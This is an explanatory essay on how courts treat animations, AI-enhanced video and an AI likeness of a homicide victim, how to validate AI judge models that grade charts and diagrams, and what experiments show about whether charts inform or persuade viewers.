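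In *Pugh v. State* (2022), a case about a killing with a vehicle, Texas's highest court for criminal cases upheld the prosecution's use of computer animations over Pugh's objection that they were unfairly prejudicial. Texas courts had long distrusted re-enactments of crimes by actors, because nobody can copy every detail of what people did. These animations instead illustrated an expert witness's reconstruction, based on physical evidence, of how the vehicle hit the victim.

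The distinction between physical evidence and human behaviour is also useful outside court. Tyre marks and damage can show where a vehicle went, but not whether the driver looked angry or the pedestrian hesitated.

### An animation that a judge kept out

In *Racz v. R.T. Merryman Trucking* (1994), a federal judge in Pennsylvania barred a trucking company from showing its animated reconstruction of a collision. Citing the saying that seeing is believing, the judge worried that jurors would rely too heavily on the animation and accept the data and assumptions behind the expert's opinion more readily than if they had to weigh that opinion against the other testimony. The judge also doubted that cross-examination could undo the impression that a computer's version must be more accurate than a spoken one.

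*Racz* and *Duenas* reflect different views of whether jurors can discount an animation when the expert behind it turns out to be wrong. They can if they treat it like an expert's sketch, but if the image stays with them after the testimony is discredited, letting them see it and then challenging it may not be enough. This is a question about memory and belief that neither court tested experimentally.

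### AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

Joshua Puloka was charged with murder after a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle, part of which a bystander filmed on a phone. In 2024 his lawyers asked a court in King County, Washington, to let the jury see a version of the footage that a video editor had sharpened with AI software.

Washington courts ask whether experts in the relevant field generally accept a method. Judge Leroy McCullough found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. The defence's expert had experience in video production but no forensic training. He didn't know what videos the software's makers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI.

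McCullough excluded the enhanced video and wrote that the software used opaque methods to show what the AI model "thinks" should be there. He also feared that the video would confuse the eyewitness testimony and lead to a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked. The original recording was still available to the jury.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned one program and one expert. Another party might do better with stronger evidence, such as a published error rate for the software on known number plates and results that other analysts have reproduced. That evidence would answer some of McCullough's objections.

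### An AI likeness at a sentencing hearing

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a court threw out the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

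Before sentencing, relatives can give victim impact statements about the person they lost and how the crime affected them. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wanted her brother to give one too. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, her husband and a friend edited a photograph of Pelkey, cloned his voice from old videos, and animated his face so that he blinked and appeared to speak. Wales wrote the speech herself, without AI, based on what she thought her brother would have said.

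The AI figure first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" and called the video a true representation of who he was. It then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also contained real footage of Pelkey.

Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI", and said he felt it was genuine. He treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own and said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He then gave Horcasitas 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available because the prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7.

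#### What the appeals court decided

On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The table shows how they treated the parts of the video.

| Part of the video | Where it came from | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of Pelkey | real recordings | acceptable |
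| Speech by the AI likeness | his sister's script, with an edited photograph and a cloned voice | unreliable |
| Statement that AI had recreated him | the video's makers | true, but no cure |

The judges wrote that the video "does not reflect actual events" and that Pelkey's thoughts in it came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". They compared it with photographs in *State v. Rose*, an earlier case about the murder of a police officer. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) explains that those photographs showed the officer's children at his grave and came close to being unfairly prejudicial. But they recorded a real event, whereas Pelkey never gave the speech in the video.

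A disclaimer didn't solve the problem because it explained only how the video was made. Brown (2026) writes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from Pelkey, the victim. The judges wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice.

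A claim list would separate "Pelkey's sister believes that he would have forgiven Horcasitas," which she can confirm, from "Pelkey forgives Horcasitas," which has no such support because he was dead and had never said it. The realistic face and voice made her belief appear to be his own statement.

#### The case for allowing the video

The state argued that the speech was reliable because Wales was close to Pelkey, her brother, and believed he would have said it. The speech was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the victims also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports their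 argument that the video accurately represented Pelkey's character.

These arguments support the general picture of Pelkey better than they support the speech. Someone can describe a friend's character accurately and still invent a quotation. Writings that showed Pelkey believed in forgiveness would make the speech plausible, but they wouldn't show what he would have said to the man who shot him.

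Before the appeal, the law professor Paul Cassell defended the use of AI in victim statements in an essay reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*. He argued that victim statements give the judge a glimpse of the life the defendant ended, and that AI builds on technologies families already use for this purpose. His argument works well for old videos and photographs, which the appeals court also accepted. It is weaker for new statements attributed to the victim, since those reflect the writer's beliefs as well as the victim's life.

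Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, and that human connection is supposed to be powerful. She also objected that the public had judged Lang by a soundbite, saying he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt in the appeals court's opinion mentions the video several times. Wales plans to read the same words herself at the new hearing, which would make clear whose words they are.

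#### How far the ruling goes

The video was shown at sentencing, after the verdict, and no jury saw it. Rules of evidence are looser at sentencing, so the appeals court didn't apply the tests for animations and simulations. It asked whether relying on the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. The decision sets a precedent for Arizona trial judges on AI depictions of victims at sentencing, but it doesn't ban AI-made evidence in general.

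Because the defence hadn't objected at the hearing, Horcasitas had to show fundamental error, which is much harder than showing an ordinary mistake. There had been little time to examine the video. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025), even the victims' lawyer learned of it only the night before. Wales said in KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) that the rest of her family and the judge first saw it in the courtroom.

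The appeals court acknowledged that the video's effect on the judge's reasoning was unclear but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Lang gave the longest term he could for manslaughter, although the video's message of forgiveness might have been expected to shorten the sentence. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, and his lawyer said in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that he would serve less time overall than prosecutors wanted because the two sentences run at the same time.

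Gault reports that the same judge, Lang, will resentence Horcasitas. Lang has already seen the video, so comparing the two sentences still won't show the video's effect. An experiment could measure that effect by giving different people the same case with the sister reading the words, the AI likeness speaking them, or no such statement.

### Proposed federal rules

Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. But a party might offer the tool's output without calling an expert. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin thinks existing rules can handle most AI evidence, but that none squarely prevents such testimony.

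The same gap could allow AI-made visuals into evidence. Mondaq's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the hypothetical example of a party offering a chart or video reconstruction made entirely by AI. If the reconstruction shows a red car causing a crash, it presents an opinion that would normally come from an expert, but no witness can explain how the system reached it.

National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that the proposed rule would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same standards as expert testimony. The rule would apply only to output that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness had said it. An AI-drawn diagram that only illustrates a surveyor's testimony would therefore still be an illustrative aid under Rule 107.

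The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts federal evidence rules, also considered what should happen after a judge admits such output. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee tentatively decided to point out that human experts and machines differ at trial, and to endorse a jury instruction like the one judges can give about expert testimony. One difference is that a lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a program.

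The proposed rule drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, considered it too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

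The drafting committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Rule 707, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LexVisio reported in August that the drafting committee planned a small conference on it in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI reconstructions.

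#### When someone says a recording is fake

Rule 707 is about whether openly machine-made evidence is reliable. Deepfakes raise the question of authenticity, meaning whether a recording is what the party offering it says it is. Under Rule 901, that party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine.

The drafting committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) but has not formally proposed it. Under the version it discussed in 2025, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. The first step stops parties from challenging recordings just because deepfakes exist.

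Fabricated evidence can do harm before anyone challenges it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and Brinsa found nothing in the public record suggesting that a forensic examination caught it.

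An animation file can be authentic, in that it is exactly what the software produced on a certain day, but unreliable because it shows the crash wrongly. The existing Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process that made it and showing that the process gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the committee that considered repealing this provision because it conflates authenticity with reliability, but warned that repeal could affect evidence from simple machines.

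### Canada's approach

Canadian judges have guidance on applying existing law to AI-made evidence. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance isn't binding and relies on familiar tools such as authentication, the history of who held a recording, and cross-examination. The guidance warns that a party may present a fake as genuine or dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

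The guidance advises judges to decide such claims on the evidence rather than on speculation about the technology. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. This approach resembles the first step of the draft American rule.

Ontario is also drafting formal rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the committee expected to release the text in November.

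### What an evaluator can borrow

To show a jury an animation, a party normally needs a sponsor, a witness who can testify that it is fair and accurate. Outside court, a checker can ask for a sponsor for each element. The table shows this check for the road accident animation.

| Element | Who can answer for it | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the junction | the surveyor | Where did you measure from? |
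| Blue car's speed before braking | the investigator | What if the road had less grip? |
| Red car's failure to slow down | the second witness | Could you see the car the whole time? |
| Blue car's driver turning to look | nobody | none |

An AI system isn't a suitable sponsor, because its explanation of why it drew something may not match how it produced the picture. The AI-made diagram in *Edwards v. Grubbs* had no identified maker, so nobody could explain its label.

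Cross-examination adds a person with a reason to find mistakes. An evaluator can imitate it by giving a second checker the data, the code and any written requests to the AI system, and asking for the best case against the picture. The checker should also be able to request new versions, such as one with lower friction or a different camera position, and needs enough time to do this work. In *Horcasitas*, the defence had the right to object but little opportunity to study the video first.

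Judges also give limiting instructions, which tell jurors how they may use what they see. In *People v. Hood*, a California murder case from the 1990s in which both sides used animations, the judge told jurors that an animation is only as good as the testimony, data and assumptions behind it. A caption can also tell viewers how to treat a visual. For the accident, "This shows the investigator's estimate, not a recording" would be clearer than "For illustration only".

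An instruction works only if viewers follow it, and researchers have used mock juries to study whether they do. As a more practical precaution, Rule 107 generally keeps illustrative aids out of the jury room, where jurors could replay an animation without the witness who explained it. Online, people often copy a chart or clip without the surrounding text, so any essential warning should be inside the picture.

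### No numerical standard

Courts have no fixed margin of error for a "fair and accurate" animation, and the federal rules don't set one. If an animation shows a car at 76 km/h and the investigator estimated 73, a judge might consider the difference trivial in a dispute about who had a green light, but important in one about whether the driver broke a 75 km/h limit.

A judge could consider the results of Iuliani and colleagues' speed tests under *Daubert*, but the Supreme Court didn't set a maximum error rate. A method that is precise enough for one dispute might be too imprecise for another.

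This flexibility suits courts, which decide one case at a time after hearing from both sides. It is less useful for comparing 500 AI-made animations, because two evaluators could apply "fair and accurate" differently and get different rankings. Evaluators need to set the tolerances before they view the animations. For the accident, they might require the animated speed to be within 1 km/h of the investigator's figure, the first point of contact to be within 20 cm of the calculated one, and the video to state the full range of possible speeds. They should also report how many animations would pass if those limits were twice as wide, since a ranking that changes would depend heavily on the limits they chose.

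## Checking the automated checker

Few evaluators have time to check 500 animations against a list of tolerances by hand, so they usually use a judge model. The judge also makes mistakes, which evaluators can measure by testing it on pictures for which people have already worked out the right answers.

### Collecting human answers

The test pictures should resemble the ones the judge will see later and include good, middling and bad work from every system being compared. In *ChartNet* (2026), GPT-4o graded data tables that other models had read from charts. Its scores correlated with a person's at 0.86 for the best model's tables, but only 0.62 for a weak model's tables.

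At least two people should separately answer the same questions as the judge, without knowing which system drew each picture or how the judge answered. If they saw the judge's answers first, they might accept a plausible mistake. A third person can settle disagreements.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a judge model each answer 100 yes/no questions about heat pump diagrams.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no |
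|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 70 | 10 |
| Person: no | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 questions, but each answered yes 80% of the time, so they would often agree by luck. Random answers in those proportions would both be yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both be no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

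κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the 80% figure also does not show that the judge missed half of the 20 faults the person found.

Kappa is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same. In one part of *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a judge disagreed with the majority of three people on only one of 130 answers, but kappa was close to 0. If the people had marked all 130 answers the same way, chance agreement would be 129/130, equal to the observed agreement, and kappa would be 0. Such a sample contains too few errors to show whether the judge can find them.

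How well people agree with each other suggests how high kappa could go. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), kappa was 0.92 between two people and about 0.85 between each of them and an automatic scorer. But they were asked to mark whether the scorer had been right, so they apparently saw its verdicts, which may have raised the agreement.

The evaluator should calculate the checker's agreement with people separately for each kind of question. *PlotCraft* (2025) reports moderate to substantial agreement between two judge models and people on most chart criteria, but a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39 on overlapping elements. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), which covers teaching diagrams, the judge model agreed well with experts on whether a diagram fitted the problem but poorly on layout, although the experts also disagreed with each other about layout.

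An automated judge can rank systems well and still miss individual errors. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade AI-written descriptions of scientific charts. GPT-4o's ranking of four models was close to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But people found invented content in 30 of the 120 descriptions, while GPT-4o flagged only 3, including 2 of those 30.

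### The validation of DEEPCHART's judge

Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-Flash, the Alibaba model that produces DEEPCHART's visual scores, on 180 charts. They took 60 from each of three kinds of source document, with equal numbers of low, medium and high scores. Two people answered each question blind, and a third settled disagreements. The model's answers matched the human ones in 94.1% of 2,339 cases, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply that about 60% would have matched by chance.

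Tang and colleagues also gave the questions to three other judge models and compared all four with one another.

| Pair of judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus | 89.8% | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-Flash | 82.4% | 0.472 |
| GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.4% | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-Flash | 77.3% | 0.427 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-VL-Flash | 77.8% | 0.418 |
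| GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini | 77.6% | 0.415 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that their scores are reasonably stable across judges, but two of the judges agreed with people less often than Qwen3-VL-Flash, the only one they compared with people directly. Qwen3-VL-Flash differed from people on 5.9% of questions. GPT-5.2 agreed with Qwen3-VL-Flash on 77.3%, so it agreed with people on at most 77.3 + 5.9 = 83.2%. The same calculation gives a limit of 83.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

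Two judges from different companies can agree with each other and both be wrong. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus differed from people on at least 16.8% and 16.3% of questions, but from each other on only 10.2%. Because every answer is yes or no, both models must have given the same wrong answer, by the human standard, on at least (16.8 + 16.3 − 10.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 11% of questions.

The validation is good evidence that Qwen3-VL-Flash answers these questions much as people do. It doesn't show that the charts are accurate, because neither the model nor the people saw the source data, so they could agree about a chart drawn from wrong numbers.

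The validation also can't show whether the questions are fair, because people answered the same questions as the judge. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models tested, wrote them. It was told to write questions whose correct answer for the reference chart is yes, so a judge that always answered yes would give every chart full marks. Adding questions whose correct answer is no would expose such a judge.

### Planting errors

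In a planted-error test, the evaluator copies a correct picture, adds one mistake of a known kind to the copy, and gives the judge both versions without identifying the faulty one. When the picture is drawn by code, it takes seconds to reverse an arrow, swap two labels, change 110 to 106 or start an axis at 98. Charts like those in ChartAttack could supply other misleading designs.

The results should show how often the judge catches each kind of error and how often it flags a correct original. If it catches all 60 reversed arrows, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar ones, because a judge that missed 5% would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

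*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on more than 4,000 cases with 40 kinds of error. Some errors were in written answers about pictures and others in generated pictures, such as a misspelt sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. People reviewed every planted error. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

In some settings the automated judges missed more than half of the errors, and they did worse on generated pictures than on written answers. They were most reliable when comparing the correct and faulty versions side by side, but an evaluator checking a new picture rarely has a correct version. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, so reading the explanations can reveal errors that the scores miss.

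Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automated judges on answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. On average, the judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers that the researchers planted for easy questions, but only 42.4% of a model's own mistakes on a more difficult set. A good test should therefore include mistakes collected from real systems.

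### Taking the picture away

An automated judge may base its answers on what such pictures usually show instead of on the picture it is given. An evaluator can test for this by asking the same questions with a blank image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models got 57–94% of answers right with the picture and 49–60% without it, so a score near the bottom of the first range is weak evidence that a model can see the picture.

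Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked vision-language models to judge which of two answers about a picture was better. GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. The judges tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when the picture contradicted it. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges do use the picture. Cai and colleagues tested 11 judges on four versions of their task. In 40 of the 44 comparisons, the judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when given blank images.

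Sometimes the questions are flawed. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) found that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks without any image. Evaluators can drop such questions, as Lin and colleagues did in their test of scientific pictures.

A tougher test pairs the question with a mismatched picture. For example, the evaluator could ask about the bakery but show a chart of a shop whose sales fell every quarter. If the judge still reports growth, it is probably not using the chart.

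Blurring one label in a chart tests whether the judge fills in text it can't read. When Oamen and colleagues did this to 228 charts, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 96% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported uncertainty in 71% of cases. In one chart, GPT-5.2 replaced the hidden label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that didn't appear anywhere in the chart. A judge that fills in unreadable labels could also overlook garbled text in a visual made by an image model.

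Irrelevant pictures can affect a judge too. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked 13 judges to classify phrases as literal or figurative using only the sentence. Adding a picture that matched the phrase's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Only 37% of the labels that differed between the two pictures moved towards the meaning shown, so the judges were mostly being inconsistent. Removing the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6% of labels. The evaluator should therefore validate the judge with the same instructions and image format as the real test.

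### Good chart readers can be poor critics

Seto and colleagues compared two skills that a chart judge needs. First, three models each answered 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 new charts. They answered each question 120 times, with the answer options in different orders. The models then looked for misleading features in 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones. For this test, they had a list of definitions and could answer that nothing was wrong.

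| Model | Chart-reading score | Wrong flags per misleading chart | Wrong flags per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1% | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 1.82 | 2.19 |

Claude was the best chart reader and the best at identifying misleading features. Its reading score is probably too low, because the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong when Claude explained them at length. Claude also raised the most false alarms, with 250 wrong flags on the 285 corrected charts. One chart can receive several flags, so the share of charts wrongly flagged may be below 88%.

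Some of these flags may be fair criticism. The most common complaint was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion, and Seto and colleagues didn't measure how many flags people would raise. All three models also did poorly at spotting cherry-picked data in line charts, which is unsurprising because a chart may not show that its maker left data out.

High average reading scores can hide specific weaknesses. On a question about reading a value from a scatter plot, the models were right 0%, 33% and 7% of the time. People had scored 85% on the equivalent question in an earlier version of the test.

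### When most claims are true

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It catches 85% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

False claims caught = 0.85 × 100 = 85

True claims flagged = 0.05 × 900 = 45

The judge flags 130 claims, of which 85 (65%) are false, and misses 15 other false claims. It wrongly flags only 5% of true claims, but there are nine times as many true claims as false ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

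| Judge | False claims in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 85%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 130 | 65% | 15 |
| Catches 85%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 58 | 15% | 1 or 2 |
| Catches 42.4%, wrongly flags 23.3% | 100 | 252 | 17% | 58 |

The last row uses the average rates for the 14 judges on Cai and colleagues' harder questions. With a judge that has those rates, 7.7% of the claims that pass are false, compared with 10% before checking. The best judges do better; Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers and 9.5% of right ones.

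Overall accuracy can hide changes in how often a judge rejects wrong answers and right ones. When Cai and colleagues added a plausible explanation to each answer, the judges rejected only about 29% of wrong answers. They also rejected fewer right answers, so average accuracy fell by less than two points. An evaluator should report both rates and shouldn't show the judge the maker's explanation of why the picture is correct.

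False alarms also add up when a picture makes many claims. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a picture whose 10 claims are all true has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of having none flagged.

If the evaluator only needs the overall error rate, they can correct for the judge's mistakes:

True error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

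In the first example, this is (0.13 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 10%, which is right. The correction works only if the judge's rates are the same in the real test as in the validation. It can't identify which claims are false.

### Shared blind spots

When one model draws a picture and a related model judges it, both may make the same mistake. A model that overlooks December in the bakery's ledger may overlook it again when checking the chart. If two judges each miss 15 of 100 errors, about 2 errors will get past both if their misses are independent, but all 15 will if they miss the same errors.

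In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 1,045 descriptions of visual puzzles and agreed with people on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.86. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, the researchers added Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge. Using another company's model is a sensible precaution, but DEEPCHART's figures suggest that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

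The evaluator can test for a shared blind spot by having models from two families draw pictures and both families judge all of them. People then mark the real errors. Suppose judge A misses 30% of the errors in its own family's pictures and 15% in the other family's. If judge B misses 20% in both sets, judge A probably has a blind spot for its own family's mistakes. If judge B's miss rate is also twice as high in the first set, those errors may be harder to see.

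### When a person needs to check

A person should check every material claim when a mistake could cause serious harm, as in a medical diagram or a reconstruction for a court. For less important work, a person can review the claims the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. In the first base-rate example, reviewing only the 130 flagged claims takes much less time than checking all 1,000, but misses the 15 errors the judge passed. A random sample of 100 of the 870 passed claims would still miss all 15 about 16% of the time.

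People should also check the kinds of error the judge handled badly in validation, and any claim on which two judges disagree. In Zhu and colleagues' test on 50 generated diagrams, the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.57. Human reviewers need the record beside the picture because they, like the judge, can't see a hidden data error from the picture alone.

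Evaluators need to validate the judge again whenever they replace it, even if the replacement comes from the same company. *HumanVQA* had to run its no-picture test on a newer Gemini model because the original was no longer accessible. Evaluators who keep the human answers and planted errors can test a replacement before relying on it.

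## Testing what viewers come to believe

A judge model can check what a picture shows, but to learn what people believe after seeing it, an evaluator has to ask them. An accurate chart can inform and persuade at once, so the evaluator also has to separate the two effects. A picture informs viewers if it brings their beliefs closer to the record, and persuades them if it moves their beliefs or attitudes in the direction its maker wants, whether or not that direction is right.

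### Does a trivial chart persuade?

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University published *Blinded with Science*, which argued that even a trivial chart makes people more likely to believe a claim. In their first experiment, participants read that a new drug cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of the 29 who saw the chart, 28 said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who didn't. Tal and Wansink thought the chart persuaded people because it looked scientific.

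*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) tested another explanation, that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out in a second experiment, with 56 students. About half an hour after reading the claim, the students had to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness, and the two groups did about equally well. But a student could remember the number without understanding it, and with so few students, the true gap between the groups could have been as large as 30 percentage points.

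Dragicevic and Jansen used a question harder to answer from memory. They asked people to imagine 20 patients who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. Since 47 ÷ 87 is 0.54, the best answer is 11. Their four experiments had 623 participants in total. In the table, an error ratio below 1 means people who saw the chart gave more accurate answers, and the brackets contain the 95% confidence interval.

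| People | Colds without and with the drug | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error with chart ÷ error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123, from 32 countries | 87% and 47% | none found | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 164, international | 83% and 63% | none found | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 176, international | 83% and 63% | none found | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 160, United States | 83% and 63% | lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

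The average of the four ratios, weighted by number of people, is about 0.83, so the chart reduced errors by roughly a sixth. Only the first experiment's interval excludes 1, and that experiment favored the chart because people without it saw the numbers only as words ("eighty-seven percent"). In the other three experiments, they also saw the numbers as digits. Some of the chart's benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from showing digits.

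Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that the chart contributed more to understanding than to persuasion, and that it probably reduced persuasion. They can't explain why their results differ from Tal and Wansink's. The biggest discrepancy was among participants who saw no chart. In the first repeat of the 56-student experiment, this group rated their belief in the drug at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.7 in the original.

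The original paper had not been retracted as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some* (2018). Tal said he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same results. A reanalysis checks the calculations but doesn't show that new participants would respond the same way. Cornell found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, according to Retraction Watch's *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018*. That finding covers his research in general and doesn't prove that this paper's data are wrong, so the failed replication is the better reason not to rely on the paper.

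### Charts and political beliefs

Viewers' existing opinions, which are often strong on political topics, may affect how much a chart persuades them. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (Pandey and colleagues, 2014) compared messages supported by bar or line charts with messages supported by tables. According to Dragicevic and Jansen's summary, charts were more persuasive than tables for people who were neutral or already sympathetic, but less persuasive for people who were opposed. Dragicevic and Jansen saw a similar pattern in their American experiment on an imaginary cold drug, where the chart did worst among people who doubted that a drug company could prevent colds.

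The World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* describes three experiments in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested whether charts can correct false beliefs. In 2008 they asked 1,000 people whether insurgent attacks in Iraq had fallen after the United States sent more troops. Among opponents of the war, about 56% of those who saw no chart wrongly believed that attacks had risen or stayed the same, compared with about a third of those who saw a chart of the attacks. More than 80% of people who disapproved of President Obama's economic record had thought that the number of people with jobs fell or stayed the same in 2010–11, and a chart of official job figures sharply reduced this false belief.

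Those two experiments compared a chart with no information, so they can't show whether a chart works better than a sentence. The third compared a chart with text. Republicans read a summary of the scientific consensus, saw a chart of temperatures since 1940, or received nothing, and then said whether global temperatures had risen over the past 30 years. The chart reduced false beliefs the most, while the text slightly increased them among those who identified strongly with the party. But the text described what scientists agreed on and the chart showed measurements from four climate institutions, so the two groups received different evidence as well as different formats. A sentence giving the measurements would have been a fairer comparison.

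In *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative* (2020), Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda showed 160 Americans a slideshow that presented the same information either in charts or in sentences. It argued, for example, that needle exchanges don't increase drug use. Participants rated 16 statements about addiction and treatment on a five-point scale before and after the slideshow. Their total score moved towards its message by an average of 6.1 points with charts and about 4.3 with text (the text average is calculated from other figures in the paper). The difference is about a tenth of a point per statement.

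Researchers compare results measured on different scales using a standardised difference (Cohen's d), which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The advantage of charts here was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.63, so it could be anywhere from negligible to medium.

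Heyer and colleagues also had half the participants predict some of the numbers before seeing them. Participants who made predictions were more likely to write that the data surprised them, and their comments suggested they had learned more, but their attitudes changed about as much as those of the other half (a standardised difference of 0.14, with an interval that includes zero). Apparently, people can learn facts from a chart without changing their minds about the policy.

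This may explain why the political experiments appear to conflict. Pandey and colleagues found that charts persuaded opponents less than tables did, yet Nyhan and Reifler's charts worked well on people with political reasons to resist them. Nyhan and Reifler asked about facts, and a person can accept that attacks in Iraq fell and still think the war was wrong. The article's headline about changing "hearts and minds" therefore overstates what the experiments measured.

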